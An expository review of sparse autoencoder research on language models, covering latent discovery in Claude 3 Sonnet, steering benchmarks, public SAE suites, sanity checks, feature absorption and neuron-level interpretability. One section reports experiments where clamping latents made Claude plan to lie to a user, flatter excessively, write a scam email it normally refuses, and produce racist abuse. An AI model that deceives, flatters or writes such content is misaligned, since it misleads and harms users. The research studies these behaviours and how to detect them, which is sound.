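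Latents can also reveal intermediate steps in an answer. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude the prompt "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", which requires inferring California from Bryant and then Sacramento from California. They set each active latent to zero in turn and measured how far Claude's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany" fell. The five latents with the largest effects represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. Looking only at the most active latents would have missed some of these, since the Lakers latent ranked 70th by activation and the California latent 97th. When the prompt asked about the team's biggest rival instead, the California latent had little effect. The researchers called the example somewhat cherry-picked, and for some other prompts the same method found mostly latents for the wording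 of the input or for the answer itself.

### Which concepts get a latent

The largest SAE's 34 million latents did not cover everything Claude 3 Sonnet had learned. The model could list all the London boroughs, but only about 60 percent of them had a corresponding latent.

To find out why some concepts had no latent, Templeton and colleagues tested 100 to 200 names from each of four categories, namely chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. For each name, they collected the five latents that fired most strongly on it, had Claude describe them, and had a person judge whether any description was specifically about that concept. Whether a concept had its own latent depended closely on how often its name appeared in the training text. Elements that were mentioned often almost always had one, while rarely mentioned elements usually did not.

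A concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when it appeared slightly less often than once per N tokens, where N is the number of working latents. For the largest SAE, that is a little less than once in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, finding a latent for something that appears once in a billion tokens would require an SAE with about a billion working latents.

The reconstruction may still capture a concept that has no latent of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that one latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City. The SAEs learned from a mixture of text very similar to Claude's own training data, so it is unclear whether a concept's frequency in that data determines what the model represents, what the SAE finds, or both.

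Templeton and colleagues suspected that Claude 3 Sonnet had orders of magnitude more features than they had found. They thought that finding all of them, in every layer, with the methods of the time would take much more compute than training the model had.

Larger SAEs also divided concepts more finely, another example of feature splitting. One latent for San Francisco in the smallest SAE corresponded to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The two larger SAEs also had new latents, such as a group about earthquakes with no counterpart nearby in the smallest.

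### Deception, flattery and bias

Templeton and colleagues also searched for latents related to possible harms. They mostly gave Claude prompts on a topic and looked for latents that fired on those prompts but not on others. They found latents for secrecy, betrayal after a long wait, excessive praise, racist and sexist language, security holes in code, and biological weapons. The latent for backdoors in code also fired on images of hidden cameras.

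Clamping some of these latents strongly changed Claude's behavior. In one test, a user claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses". Claude normally pointed out that the saying is old, but with the praise latent at five times its maximum, it called the user an unmatched genius. With the secrecy latent at five times its maximum, Claude planned in its private notes to lie to the user. Clamping a latent for scam emails made it write a scam email it would ordinarily refuse to write. With a latent for hatred and slurs at twenty times its maximum, Claude alternated between racist abuse and condemning itself for it, which the researchers found unnerving.

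Clamping latents could also make Claude more honest. When a user asked it to forget a word, Claude normally claimed that it had, although a transformer cannot forget in this way. A latent for inner conflict was active just before the reply. Clamping it to twice its maximum made Claude reveal the word and explain that it could not forget things. Clamping a latent for openness and honesty had the same effect.

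Templeton and colleagues warned against reading much into the existence of such latents. Knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things, and a model trained on many stories of betrayal should be expected to represent betrayal. They had found latents that might plausibly help with safety but had not shown that any did. The clamping tests also need careful interpretation, because holding a latent at several times its highest natural value may make the model write something it would never write otherwise.

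Asking Claude about itself, with questions such as "What's going on in your head?", activated latents for ghosts and souls, for artificial intelligence escaping human control, and for saying "I'm fine" without meaning it. These activations don't imply that the model has hostile goals or is conscious. The researchers note that a model might use a latent about emotions while explaining that it has no emotions.

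### Testing steering on benchmarks

Most of the clamping results came from single conversations. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) used multiple-choice tests instead, with 29 latents from the largest SAE that relate to social bias or political views. The researchers added each latent's direction at strengths from −20 to 20. They measured general knowledge with two benchmarks and bias with BBQ, a set of questions that tests for nine kinds of social stereotype. They also tested the model's views on abortion and immigration.

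Steering any of the 29 latents between −5 and 5 did little damage to general knowledge. Outside this range, accuracy dropped sharply, and some versions of the model became unusable.

Within the safe range, steering often changed the intended answers, but it also changed others. When the strength of a latent that fires on discussions of gender bias went from −5 to 5, the gender bias score rose by 10 percent and the age bias score by 13 percent. Templeton and colleagues had seen a hint of the effect on gender bias when they clamped a similar latent and asked Claude to complete a sentence about a nurse. Claude stopped using "he" and used only "she". On immigration, a latent for anti-abortion views increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percent, while a latent about immigration itself changed them by only 3.9 percent.

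Anthropic attributes these surprises partly to how researchers choose latents. They name a latent after the texts that activate it, but adding its direction may not have a matching effect. If a latent fires on text about discrimination, adding its direction could make the model's answers more discriminatory, less so, or neither.

The most encouraging result was that strengthening either of two latents, one for neutrality and one for considering multiple perspectives, tended to reduce bias scores in all nine categories. At a strength of 5, the multiple-perspectives latent lowered the age bias score by 17 percent and the disability bias score by 7 percent without reducing accuracy on the bias questions. The neutrality latent may have slightly reduced accuracy. The results cover only a few latents out of millions, with ten sampled answers per question. The method also changed how Claude read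 the question, as well as how it answered, and ordinary prompting was about as precise in preliminary tests.

Steering had similar side effects in a different model. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that steering Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, towards refusing requests also made it refuse harmless ones more often. Its scores on tests of factual recall and reasoning fell too, and refusals could not explain the drop because it never refused a test question.

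### From private models to public suites

Outside researchers could not repeat most of this work because Claude 3 Sonnet is a private model. Gao and colleagues trained their SAE on a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, which is also private. They published a tool for browsing the latents but released SAEs only for open models such as GPT-2 small.

Google DeepMind (2024) announced a large public alternative, Gemma Scope, in July 2024. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes more than 400 JumpReLU SAEs for the open Gemma 2 models, or over 2,000 counting versions with different sparsity. In the two smaller models, they cover the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream at every layer. Training used more than a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3, and the stored activations took up about 20 pebibytes (roughly 22 million gigabytes). Researchers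 at Fudan University and two Shanghai institutes soon trained 256 SAEs covering every layer and sublayer of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, described in *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024).

Google DeepMind's second suite covers Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, including their chat versions, and uses Matryoshka training. *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports about 110 petabytes of stored data and over 1 trillion trained parameters. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* mentions, however, that the suite's developers had by then made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

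The second suite also contains many transcoders. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) defines a transcoder as a network that reads the input to an MLP and predicts the MLP's output through a sparse code, whereas an SAE reconstructs its own input. If attention patterns are held fixed, the direct connections between the latents of two transcoders are linear, so researchers can calculate how much one latent contributes to another and trace a computation through the model. Cross-layer transcoders model several MLPs together, because a single feature may be spread over several layers.

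Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, followed in 2026. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), by the company's Qwen Team, covers every layer of seven models, and the team uses the SAEs as tools for developing models. In one example, a Qwen3 model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The team found a highly active latent for Chinese text, and suppressing it removed the Chinese. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), He, Wang and colleagues, another Alibaba group, trained SAEs on the chat versions of three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

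| SAEs | Year | Language model | Layers covered | Latents per SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | The middle layer | 1 million to 34 million |
| Gao and colleagues | 2024 | GPT-4 | One layer, five-sixths of the way through | 16 million in the largest |
| Gemma Scope | 2024 | Gemma 2 (2B, 9B and 27B) | All layers of 2B and 9B, three of 27B | 16,000 to 1 million |
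| Llama Scope | 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | All | 32,000 or 128,000 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | 2025 | Gemma 3 (270M to 27B) | All | 16,000 to 1 million |
| Qwen-Scope | 2026 | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models (1.7B to 35B) | All | 32,000 to 128,000 |

The public SAEs are much narrower than the largest private ones, but they cover whole models. In *Under the hood of a reasoning model*, the interpretability company Goodfire released two SAEs for DeepSeek R1, the first public ones for a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, now also lists SAEs for Gemma 4, Olmo 3 and OpenAI's open gpt-oss models.

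Reconstruction scores from different suites are not always comparable. A few activations, often at the first token of a text, are far larger than the rest and can dominate a squared error. The Qwen Team left such activations out of training but, according to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), did not specify the exact cutoff. That paper measured reconstruction error in 44 released SAEs from Google, OpenAI and the Llama Scope team.

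## Tests against random directions and known features

Nobody has a list of the features that Gemma 2 or Claude 3 Sonnet represents, so researchers can't check directly whether an SAE with a low reconstruction error has found them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used two indirect checks. They trained SAEs on artificial activations whose features they had chosen, and they compared SAEs for real language models with versions they had prevented from learning properly.

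### Planted features

SAEs passed the artificial test when Conjecture ran it in 2022 with twice as many features as dimensions. SAEs for language models often have 32 or more latents per dimension, so Korznikov and colleagues planted 3,200 features, each a random direction, in 100 dimensions. The features switched on independently of one another, about 20 at a time. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20 to match the number of features and how many were active at once, which researchers don't know for a real model.

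The test measures recovery by cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two directions of length one. It is 1 when the directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. For each planted feature, the researchers looked for a latent whose direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the feature's direction.

In the first version, all features were equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features. The BatchTopK SAE found 3. The TopK SAE, which uses exactly 20 latents on every input, recovered 99.9 percent. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to its stricter rule, which leaves less room for other ways of fitting the data. Its success also shows that the features could be recovered from this data, so the data alone doesn't explain why the other SAEs failed.

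Features of real text are unlikely to be equally common. In the second version, the most common feature appeared in about one input in 16 and the rarest in about one in 316,000. All four SAEs explained 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the others 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them among the most common. The Matryoshka SAE found slightly more features of medium frequency but missed some of the most common ones.

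With these frequencies, the most common 8 percent of features account for just over half of all feature occurrences, and the most common 43 percent account for about 99 percent. Missing a rare feature therefore raises an SAE's training loss very little, so training puts little pressure on the SAE to use a latent for it, even if it is the feature a researcher wants to find. Templeton and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet, where rarely mentioned elements and cities usually had no latent of their own.

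Real features also tend to occur together, while the planted ones were independent. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the test on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark with correlated features. With 20 active latents, the cosine similarity between a feature and its best match averaged 0.64 in the TopK SAE and between 0.31 and 0.44 in the others. On this benchmark, ranking the SAEs by explained variance gave the same order as ranking them by feature recovery. Explained variance may therefore help to rank SAEs trained on the same data, even though a high value doesn't guarantee good recovery.

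### Random directions in real models

For the second check, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one of Llama 3 8B, with 32 latents per dimension. Alongside each they trained three handicapped versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** every latent's direction is random and stays fixed, so only the encoder and the biases learn.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction starts out random and can move, but its cosine with its starting position must stay at 0.8 or above.
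- **Frozen encoder:** every latent's template is random and stays fixed, so training can change only the threshold at which the latent fires and the direction it adds.

The soft-frozen version came from the observation that a JumpReLU SAE explained 80 percent of the variance after 5 percent of ordinary training, when most of its directions had barely moved from their random starting positions. By the end of training, it explained 86 percent.

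Besides explained variance, the comparison used three tests. In automated interpretation, GPT-4o mini predicted from a latent's description which of 100 passages would activate it. Sparse probing measures how well the single best latent classifies texts, for example by sentiment. It is similar to Gao and colleagues' test with 61 classification tasks. Guessing would score 0.5 on either of these first two tests. In causal editing, the researchers replaced the values of some latents on a word such as "Paris" with their values on "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan while still treating French as its language. The score is the average of how often the edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves other facts unchanged.

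The handicapped versions came close to the fully trained SAEs, with headline scores of 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretation, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. The scores are less consistently close in the full results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 160 active latents.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
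| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The headline figures for probing and causal editing come from different versions of the SAE. The frozen decoder did well at probing but badly at editing, and the soft-frozen decoder did the reverse. In 30 comparisons across all three layers, the fully trained SAE was significantly better on explained variance in all 30, on probing in 21 and on causal editing in 20. Each version had only three training runs, so the remaining comparisons don't show that the versions were equal.

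The causal editing scores are hard to interpret at the other two layers, where every version, including the fully trained one, scored between 0.48 and 0.53. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, because it would preserve every fact and change none. One frozen-decoder SAE on Llama 3 8B failed completely, with an explained variance of zero and probing at chance, yet it scored 0.49 on causal editing, against 0.53 for the fully trained SAE. Because the test barely separates a working SAE from a broken one, similar scores on it are weak evidence of what the working SAE has learned.

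### How random the baselines were

These results would show that SAEs learn little only if the handicapped versions had themselves learned little. The soft-frozen decoder had more freedom than its name suggests. A direction of length one whose cosine with its start is 0.8 has the form

d = 0.8·r + 0.6·u

where r is the random start and u is any direction at right angles to it. The free part, 0.6·u, has 0.6² = 36 percent of the squared length. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with any given feature, but a soft-frozen latent can turn towards the feature until the cosine is about 0.6. Its encoder is also free to learn when the feature is present.

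Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature having a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with any of the random starting directions is below 1 in 10³¹⁵. This rules out exact matches between latents and features, but not partial matches with a cosine similarity of 0.6.

They also raised the minimum cosine to 0.95, which leaves less than 10 percent of the squared length free and lowers the best possible match to about 0.3. Explained variance dropped to 0.69, but probing fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and causal editing from 0.73 to 0.68, so most of the performance on these two tests did not depend on the full 36 percent. Some movement does seem to matter for causal editing, since the score was only 0.55 when the directions could not move at all.

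The frozen decoder also had two advantages. Korznikov and colleagues drew its directions to match the correlations in real activations, because this worked better than choosing them uniformly at random. Its encoder could also learn, and interpretation and probing measure only when a latent fires, which depends on the encoder alone. The frozen encoder is therefore the stricter control for those two tests, and it did worse. Only about 30 percent of its latents scored above 0.7 on interpretation. Its probing score of 0.64 is still well above chance, which Korznikov and colleagues explain by the number of latents, since some of the 73,728 will match almost any concept by accident.

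Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual tests cannot show that an SAE has found meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the tests, not a rejection of SAEs, and recommend training the three handicapped versions alongside any new SAE and reporting the gap on each test. Their results support this conclusion but not the stronger claim that trained SAEs are no better than random ones.

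### Feature absorption

An SAE can find a real feature and still be misleading about when it is present. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this using a property that is easy to check, the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few words with their first letters, asked for the first letter of another word, and used the Gemma Scope SAEs to examine the activations on that word.

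At layer 3, latent 6510 seemed to represent "starts with S". It fired on most words beginning with S, but not on "short", although the model could name the first letter of "short" and a linear probe detected it. Latent 1085, which responds to "short" in its various spellings, fired instead. The direction of latent 1085 had a cosine of 0.12 with the probe's direction for S, about a fifth of the value for latent 6510. But latent 1085 fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the S direction to the activation.

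Chanin and colleagues tested whether the model was using the S component in the direction of latent 1085, the latent for "short". They set each latent to zero in turn and measured how much the model's preference for the correct letter fell. On "short", latent 1085 had by far the largest effect, but the effect disappeared when they first removed the S component from its direction. The latent had therefore absorbed the feature "starts with S".

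The cause is the same pressure for sparsity that produces feature splitting. Suppose that "short" and "starts with S" are perpendicular directions of length one, both present with strength 1. Two separate latents reconstruct the activation with an L1 penalty of 2λ. A single latent pointing halfway between them, with strength √2, gives the same reconstruction with a penalty of about 1.41λ. The "starts with S" latent still activates on other S words but learns not to activate on "short".

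Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four planted features. The SAE recovered all four when they fired independently. When one feature fired only alongside another, the latent for the more general feature stopped firing whenever the specific feature was present, and the direction of the specific feature's latent became the sum of the two features' directions.

"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every SAE tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope, and found it more common in wider and sparser ones. The count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the general latent doesn't activate at all and a single other latent dominates. Making the SAEs less sparse reduced absorption but produced more false positives, and none of the SAEs identified first letters as well as a linear probe. If a latent for deception had similar gaps, its inactivity would be weak evidence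 that a model was being honest.

### Whether there is a right set of latents

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a large enough SAE would find an ideal set of features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* calls such a set canonical if it is unique, complete (no feature is missing) and atomic (no feature divides into simpler ones). It tests completeness and atomicity, mainly using eight GPT-2 small SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents.

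To test whether a smaller SAE was complete, the researchers added latents to it from a larger SAE, one at a time. If the reconstruction improved, the latent carried information that the smaller SAE had missed. If it got worse, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and the reconstruction now included it twice. They found many latents of both kinds. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one that fired on the phrase "make sure".

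To test whether latents were atomic, the researchers trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE rebuilt each direction from about four of its 2,304 latents. The direction for Albert Einstein split into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o mini picked the right latent from five options 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

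Training for sparsity also favours such combinations. With three colours and three shapes, six latents can describe any coloured shape, with two active at a time. An SAE with nine latents can give each combination its own, so that only one is active. Making an SAE wider can therefore add latents for combinations as well as for features it had missed.

The evidence is fairly direct on missing features but weaker on atomicity. The meta-SAE explained only 55 percent of the variance in the directions, and some of the unexplained variance may be specific to Einstein. The researchers also tested only two language models and none of the largest SAEs. They remain unsure whether canonical features exist, and advise choosing an SAE's width to suit the task.

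### The case for atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) draw a more hopeful conclusion in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most K directions from a fixed set of M "atoms", and that different sparse combinations can be told apart. They prove that, if the model uses a rich enough range of combinations, this description is essentially the only efficient one. No exact alternative can use fewer directions per activation, and any alternative with a smaller set must use at least twice as many for some activations.

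Their main theorem concerns SAEs that are too small to hold every atom. Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the atoms' frequencies, from the most common to the rarest. An SAE with m latents and suitable sparsity recovers atom i if

pᵢ ≥ C · (pₘ₊₁ + pₘ₊₂ + … + p_M)

where C is a constant that does not depend on m or M. The sum on the right is the total frequency of all the atoms beyond the m most common. It shrinks as the SAE grows, so wider SAEs should recover a longer and longer list of atoms, starting with the most common. The guarantee is weak: if frequencies fall with the square of an atom's rank, the list grows only with the square root of m. In simulations, Peng and colleagues recovered far more atoms than this.

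Both this theorem and the planted-feature test link a feature's recovery to how often it occurs, but they suggest different remedies. Peng and colleagues would expect a wider SAE to find more of the rare features. In the planted-feature test, the SAEs had one latent for each feature, yet most still missed over 90 percent of them. This doesn't refute the theorem, which applies only to SAEs whose error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible. Those SAEs left 29 percent of the variance unexplained, and the true features would have left much less. The theorem does not show that training will produce a nearly optimal SAE.

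Peng and colleagues tested three predictions of the theory with TopK SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents. They trained the SAEs on about 90 million texts, using two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into a single vector.

The first prediction is that many latents in a small SAE have counterparts in every larger one. In SAEs with 4,096 latents, 73 percent of the directions for the Google model and 69 percent for the other model had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in all five larger SAEs. Common latents were more likely to persist than rare ones, as the theory predicts.

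Wider SAEs were less stable, however. When the researchers retrained an SAE with 4,096 latents from a different random start, 87 percent of its directions had a match in the new version, compared with 54 percent for an SAE with 32,768 latents. A cosine of 0.7 is also a loose standard for a match, since about half of a direction's squared length can be perpendicular to the direction it matches.

The second prediction is that SAEs trained on different datasets should share latents for the features common in both. Between 26 and 59 percent of SAE directions matched across five sets of training texts, some of which overlapped. At most 15 percent of principal components matched, and typically about 1 percent did.

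The third prediction is that a sufficiently large SAE should have latents for both a general feature and its special cases, which would reverse the losses from splitting and absorption. Peng and colleagues use pets, dogs and cats as an example. If an SAE has one latent available for these concepts, it learns a general pet direction. With two, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and no latent fires for pets in general. With three, it can learn a separate latent for each concept.

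They tested this on the first letters of words, cities and their countries and continents, and biological classifications. At every level, from the most general category to the most specific, single latents identified the categories best in one of the two largest SAEs. Words starting with "a" followed the predicted pattern:

| Latents in the SAE | Share of words on which the "a" latent fires: "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
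|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The largest SAE also had separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as". But it was allowed 128 active latents per text, compared with 32 for the two smaller ones. When the researchers gave the smaller SAEs the same allowance, the dip in the middle disappeared. They suggest that splitting may come mainly from too strict a limit on active latents. If so, making an SAE wider will not be enough to prevent splitting, which fits Chanin and colleagues' finding that wider SAEs with few active latents absorb more.

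These results are evidence against the view that larger SAEs only split the same concepts into finer pieces. They don't establish that the stable latents are atoms, since SAEs could agree because they share a training method. Peng and colleagues studied embeddings of whole texts, and suggest testing the theory on the residual stream next.

### A language model with known units

Tests with planted features have known answers but involve no language. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a language model meant to have known units. It is a five-layer transformer trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons but keeps only the 8 most active on each token, so its output is a weighted sum of eight known vectors, which is the structure an SAE assumes.

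The neurons seem to be meaningful units. They scored 0.87 on automated interpretation, compared with 0.61 for an ordinary transformer that predicted text equally well. Causal tests also support this. The model predicts "eat" after "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", and 11 neurons across the five layers were enough to reproduce 95 percent of that word's probability. One of them responds to hunger, and setting it to a strongly negative value made "eat" much less likely. Fourteen of 15 other prompts had similar circuits with at most 50 neurons.

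They then trained an SAE on the output of the middle layer's MLP, with 8,192 latents and 8 active at a time, so it could have learned the correct answer. Its relative squared error was only 3.8 percent, but on average a neuron's vector had a cosine of just 0.47 with the closest decoder direction. That is still better than chance, because the closest of 8,192 random directions in the model's 256 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.24.

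A transcoder with the same width and sparsity did considerably better. It predicted the MLP's output from its input with an error of 1 percent, and its average cosine with the true vectors was 0.71. It still did better when the researchers changed the number of active latents or used BatchTopK or Matryoshka training. These changes removed the exact correspondence between the transcoder's form and the MLP's, which might have given the transcoder an unfair advantage. The researchers suggest that an SAE can get a low error with directions that are convenient for reconstruction, while a transcoder also has to reproduce how the MLP responds to its input.

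Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina also used the model to study superposition. They trained an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one with 8,192. Each sparse neuron's activity was concentrated on about 20 neurons in the smaller MLP, and each of those drew on about 150 sparse neurons. One neuron in the smaller MLP mixed signals related to body parts, verbs after "they", and expressions of time. The superposition hypothesis predicts this mixing when a network must fit many sparse features into fewer neurons, though here the researchers imposed both the sparsity and the compression. The model is tiny, and its neurons mostly represent wording, characters' states and storytelling conventions, so it doesn't test whether SAEs can recover more abstract features.

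## The case for reading neurons directly

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina had to design a special transformer to get readable neurons, but Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, thinks ordinary networks already have them. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026, he argues that researchers misread the classic polysemantic neurons and can study a network's own neurons without first training an SAE to untangle them.

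Cammarata helped establish the view he now rejects. He co-wrote *Zoom In* (2020) with Chris Olah and others, and the paper made the classic examples well known. He also started the 2023 OpenAI project in which GPT-4 described the neurons of GPT-2. Researchers could interpret about 1.7 percent of those neurons by the project's most generous measure.

He presents the new essay as an informal working hypothesis. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it benefits if people believe networks are readable, but it had also invested in the approach he criticizes. For example, it trained an SAE on Llama 3 8B for *understanding and steering llama 3*.

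### Rereading the image models

The most famous polysemantic neuron, 4e:55 in the 2014 image classifier InceptionV1, responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a sharp V shape. DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the essay, adds that fox faces and some flames and jets of water also activate the neuron, while soft, round shapes suppress it.

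*Zoom In* also showed a car feature that seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons. Cammarata and Olah took this for superposition, in which the network stores the car feature across unrelated neurons and later neurons read it back out. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit of this kind. In *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, another Chinese account of the essay, 高 (2026) explains that the supposed dog neurons respond to symmetrical objects facing the camera. Researchers had visualized each neuron by adjusting an image to activate it as strongly as possible, which produced pictures of dogs because the training set contained so many of them.

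Researchers originally found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1. Cammarata blames flaws in the architecture that overloaded the late layers. He compared InceptionV1 with ConvNeXt, a modern design with residual connections, using the same training data and a similar number of parameters. In ConvNeXt, 99 to 100 percent of last-layer neurons were easily interpretable. Better tools explain part of the gap, since they also make the original InceptionV1 more readable, but Cammarata still found its deep layers messy when he retrained it.

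If superposition were the cause, each neuron in a smaller network should respond to more unrelated things. Cammarata trained versions of the modern network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the smaller ones instead responded to broader categories, such as cars in general rather than particular kinds of car. He also cut one InceptionV1 layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. Neurons for continuous curves and closed loops replaced those that had detected curves at particular angles.

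Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina got the opposite result when they compressed their sparse MLP into fewer neurons, which then mixed unrelated signals. But their smaller MLP had to reproduce everything the larger one computed, and the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues had to recover a fixed list of features. Cammarata's smaller networks, by contrast, could learn different, coarser features. Superposition may therefore depend on whether a network can perform well without fine distinctions, and a language model that has to predict rare facts may be less able to do so than an image classifier.

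Cammarata explains neurons that look polysemantic as the result of recursive generalization. During training, a neuron extends from one pattern to related ones, and from those to others. One language model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In one illustration, a neuron for yellow flowers spreads to other yellow things, round things, dogs in flower fields and eventually broccoli. Someone who saw only the flowers and the broccoli would think the combination arbitrary.

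But one can connect almost any two things with enough steps in between. The explanation is more convincing when researchers have watched the steps happen during training, as Cammarata says he has. A useful control would be to pair random inputs and see how often people find an equally plausible chain between them.

### How a SwiGLU neuron computes

For language models, Cammarata's main figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. He estimates that about 90 percent of neuron "poles" have one main job, 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. Neurons have two poles because Qwen models use a type of MLP called SwiGLU, in which each neuron compares the input x with two templates:

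a = SiLU(w_gate · x) × (w_up · x)

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. The gate template therefore mostly determines whether the neuron is on, and the up template determines the sign of its activation. The neuron adds a · w_down to the residual stream, where w_down is the same direction for every input.

| w_gate · x | w_up · x | Activation a |
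|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.72 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.72 |
| −1 | 2 | −0.54 |
| −1 | −2 | 0.54 |

Cammarata counts poles, so a neuron with one function when positive and an unrelated function when negative would count as two clean poles. He also warns that the percentages depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also activates weakly on stories of other voyages and steam engines. His 90 percent is therefore not comparable with the 2023 ratings by Bricken and colleagues, which covered the whole range of activation strengths and gave the median neuron a zero.

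### Removing the weak activations

Focusing on strong activations is reasonable if the weak ones hardly matter. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in the essay's companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Each layer of this mixture-of-experts model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Setting the weakest 92.2 percent of the experts' activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent. The researchers concluded that neurons have most of their influence when their activation is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

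They also describe restoring the model's reasoning with "double-negative" activations, like the one in the last row of the table. This suggests that the cuts harmed reasoning more than the average loss shows.

In a critical reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) pointed out that Goodfire's test left one expert untouched, the shared expert that processes every token. When that expert's neurons are counted, the model kept about 18 percent of its active neurons, not 7.8 percent. A better selection method, which ranked all the neurons together, needed 12 percent for the same loss.

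The same reply extended the test to 23 open models. Within the 2.9 percent limit, the smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9 percent of its neurons on each token and the largest needed 21.5 percent. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A large model therefore has many more neurons to read, though these counts don't show whether the neurons are readable.

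Using a mixture-of-experts model may also have helped. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports that neurons in such models are significantly less polysemantic than neurons in ordinary, or dense, models. This may be because the router sends each expert a limited range of tokens. In two such models, inneratom-ai found that much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from this sorting, but it has not yet checked the model Goodfire used. Cammarata reports roughly similar results for mixture-of-experts and dense models.

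### Modes and descriptions

Tigges and colleagues define a neuron's function by its place in the network rather than by the texts that activate it. They trace which earlier neurons drive it in a given case and how its output affects later neurons, then cluster these circuits into "modes". Two texts with nothing obvious in common can belong to the same mode. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for the vast majority of their causal effect. One neuron, for example, had a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes.

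Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic, which by the usual definition includes any neuron with several unrelated modes. They add that the modes are few and describable, and that the rest of the network can distinguish them. These properties make neurons more practical to study, but they are only weak evidence against superposition, which also allows unrelated features to share a neuron if they rarely occur together. The better test is how often a neuron's modes are related.

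Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, approached this question by looking at neurons' outputs. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct makes "John" more likely both in a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. By this standard, the neuron has a single function, even though the prompts are unrelated. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. The John neuron would still be a poor detector of text about the Bible, and many people want to use SAE latents for that kind of detection.

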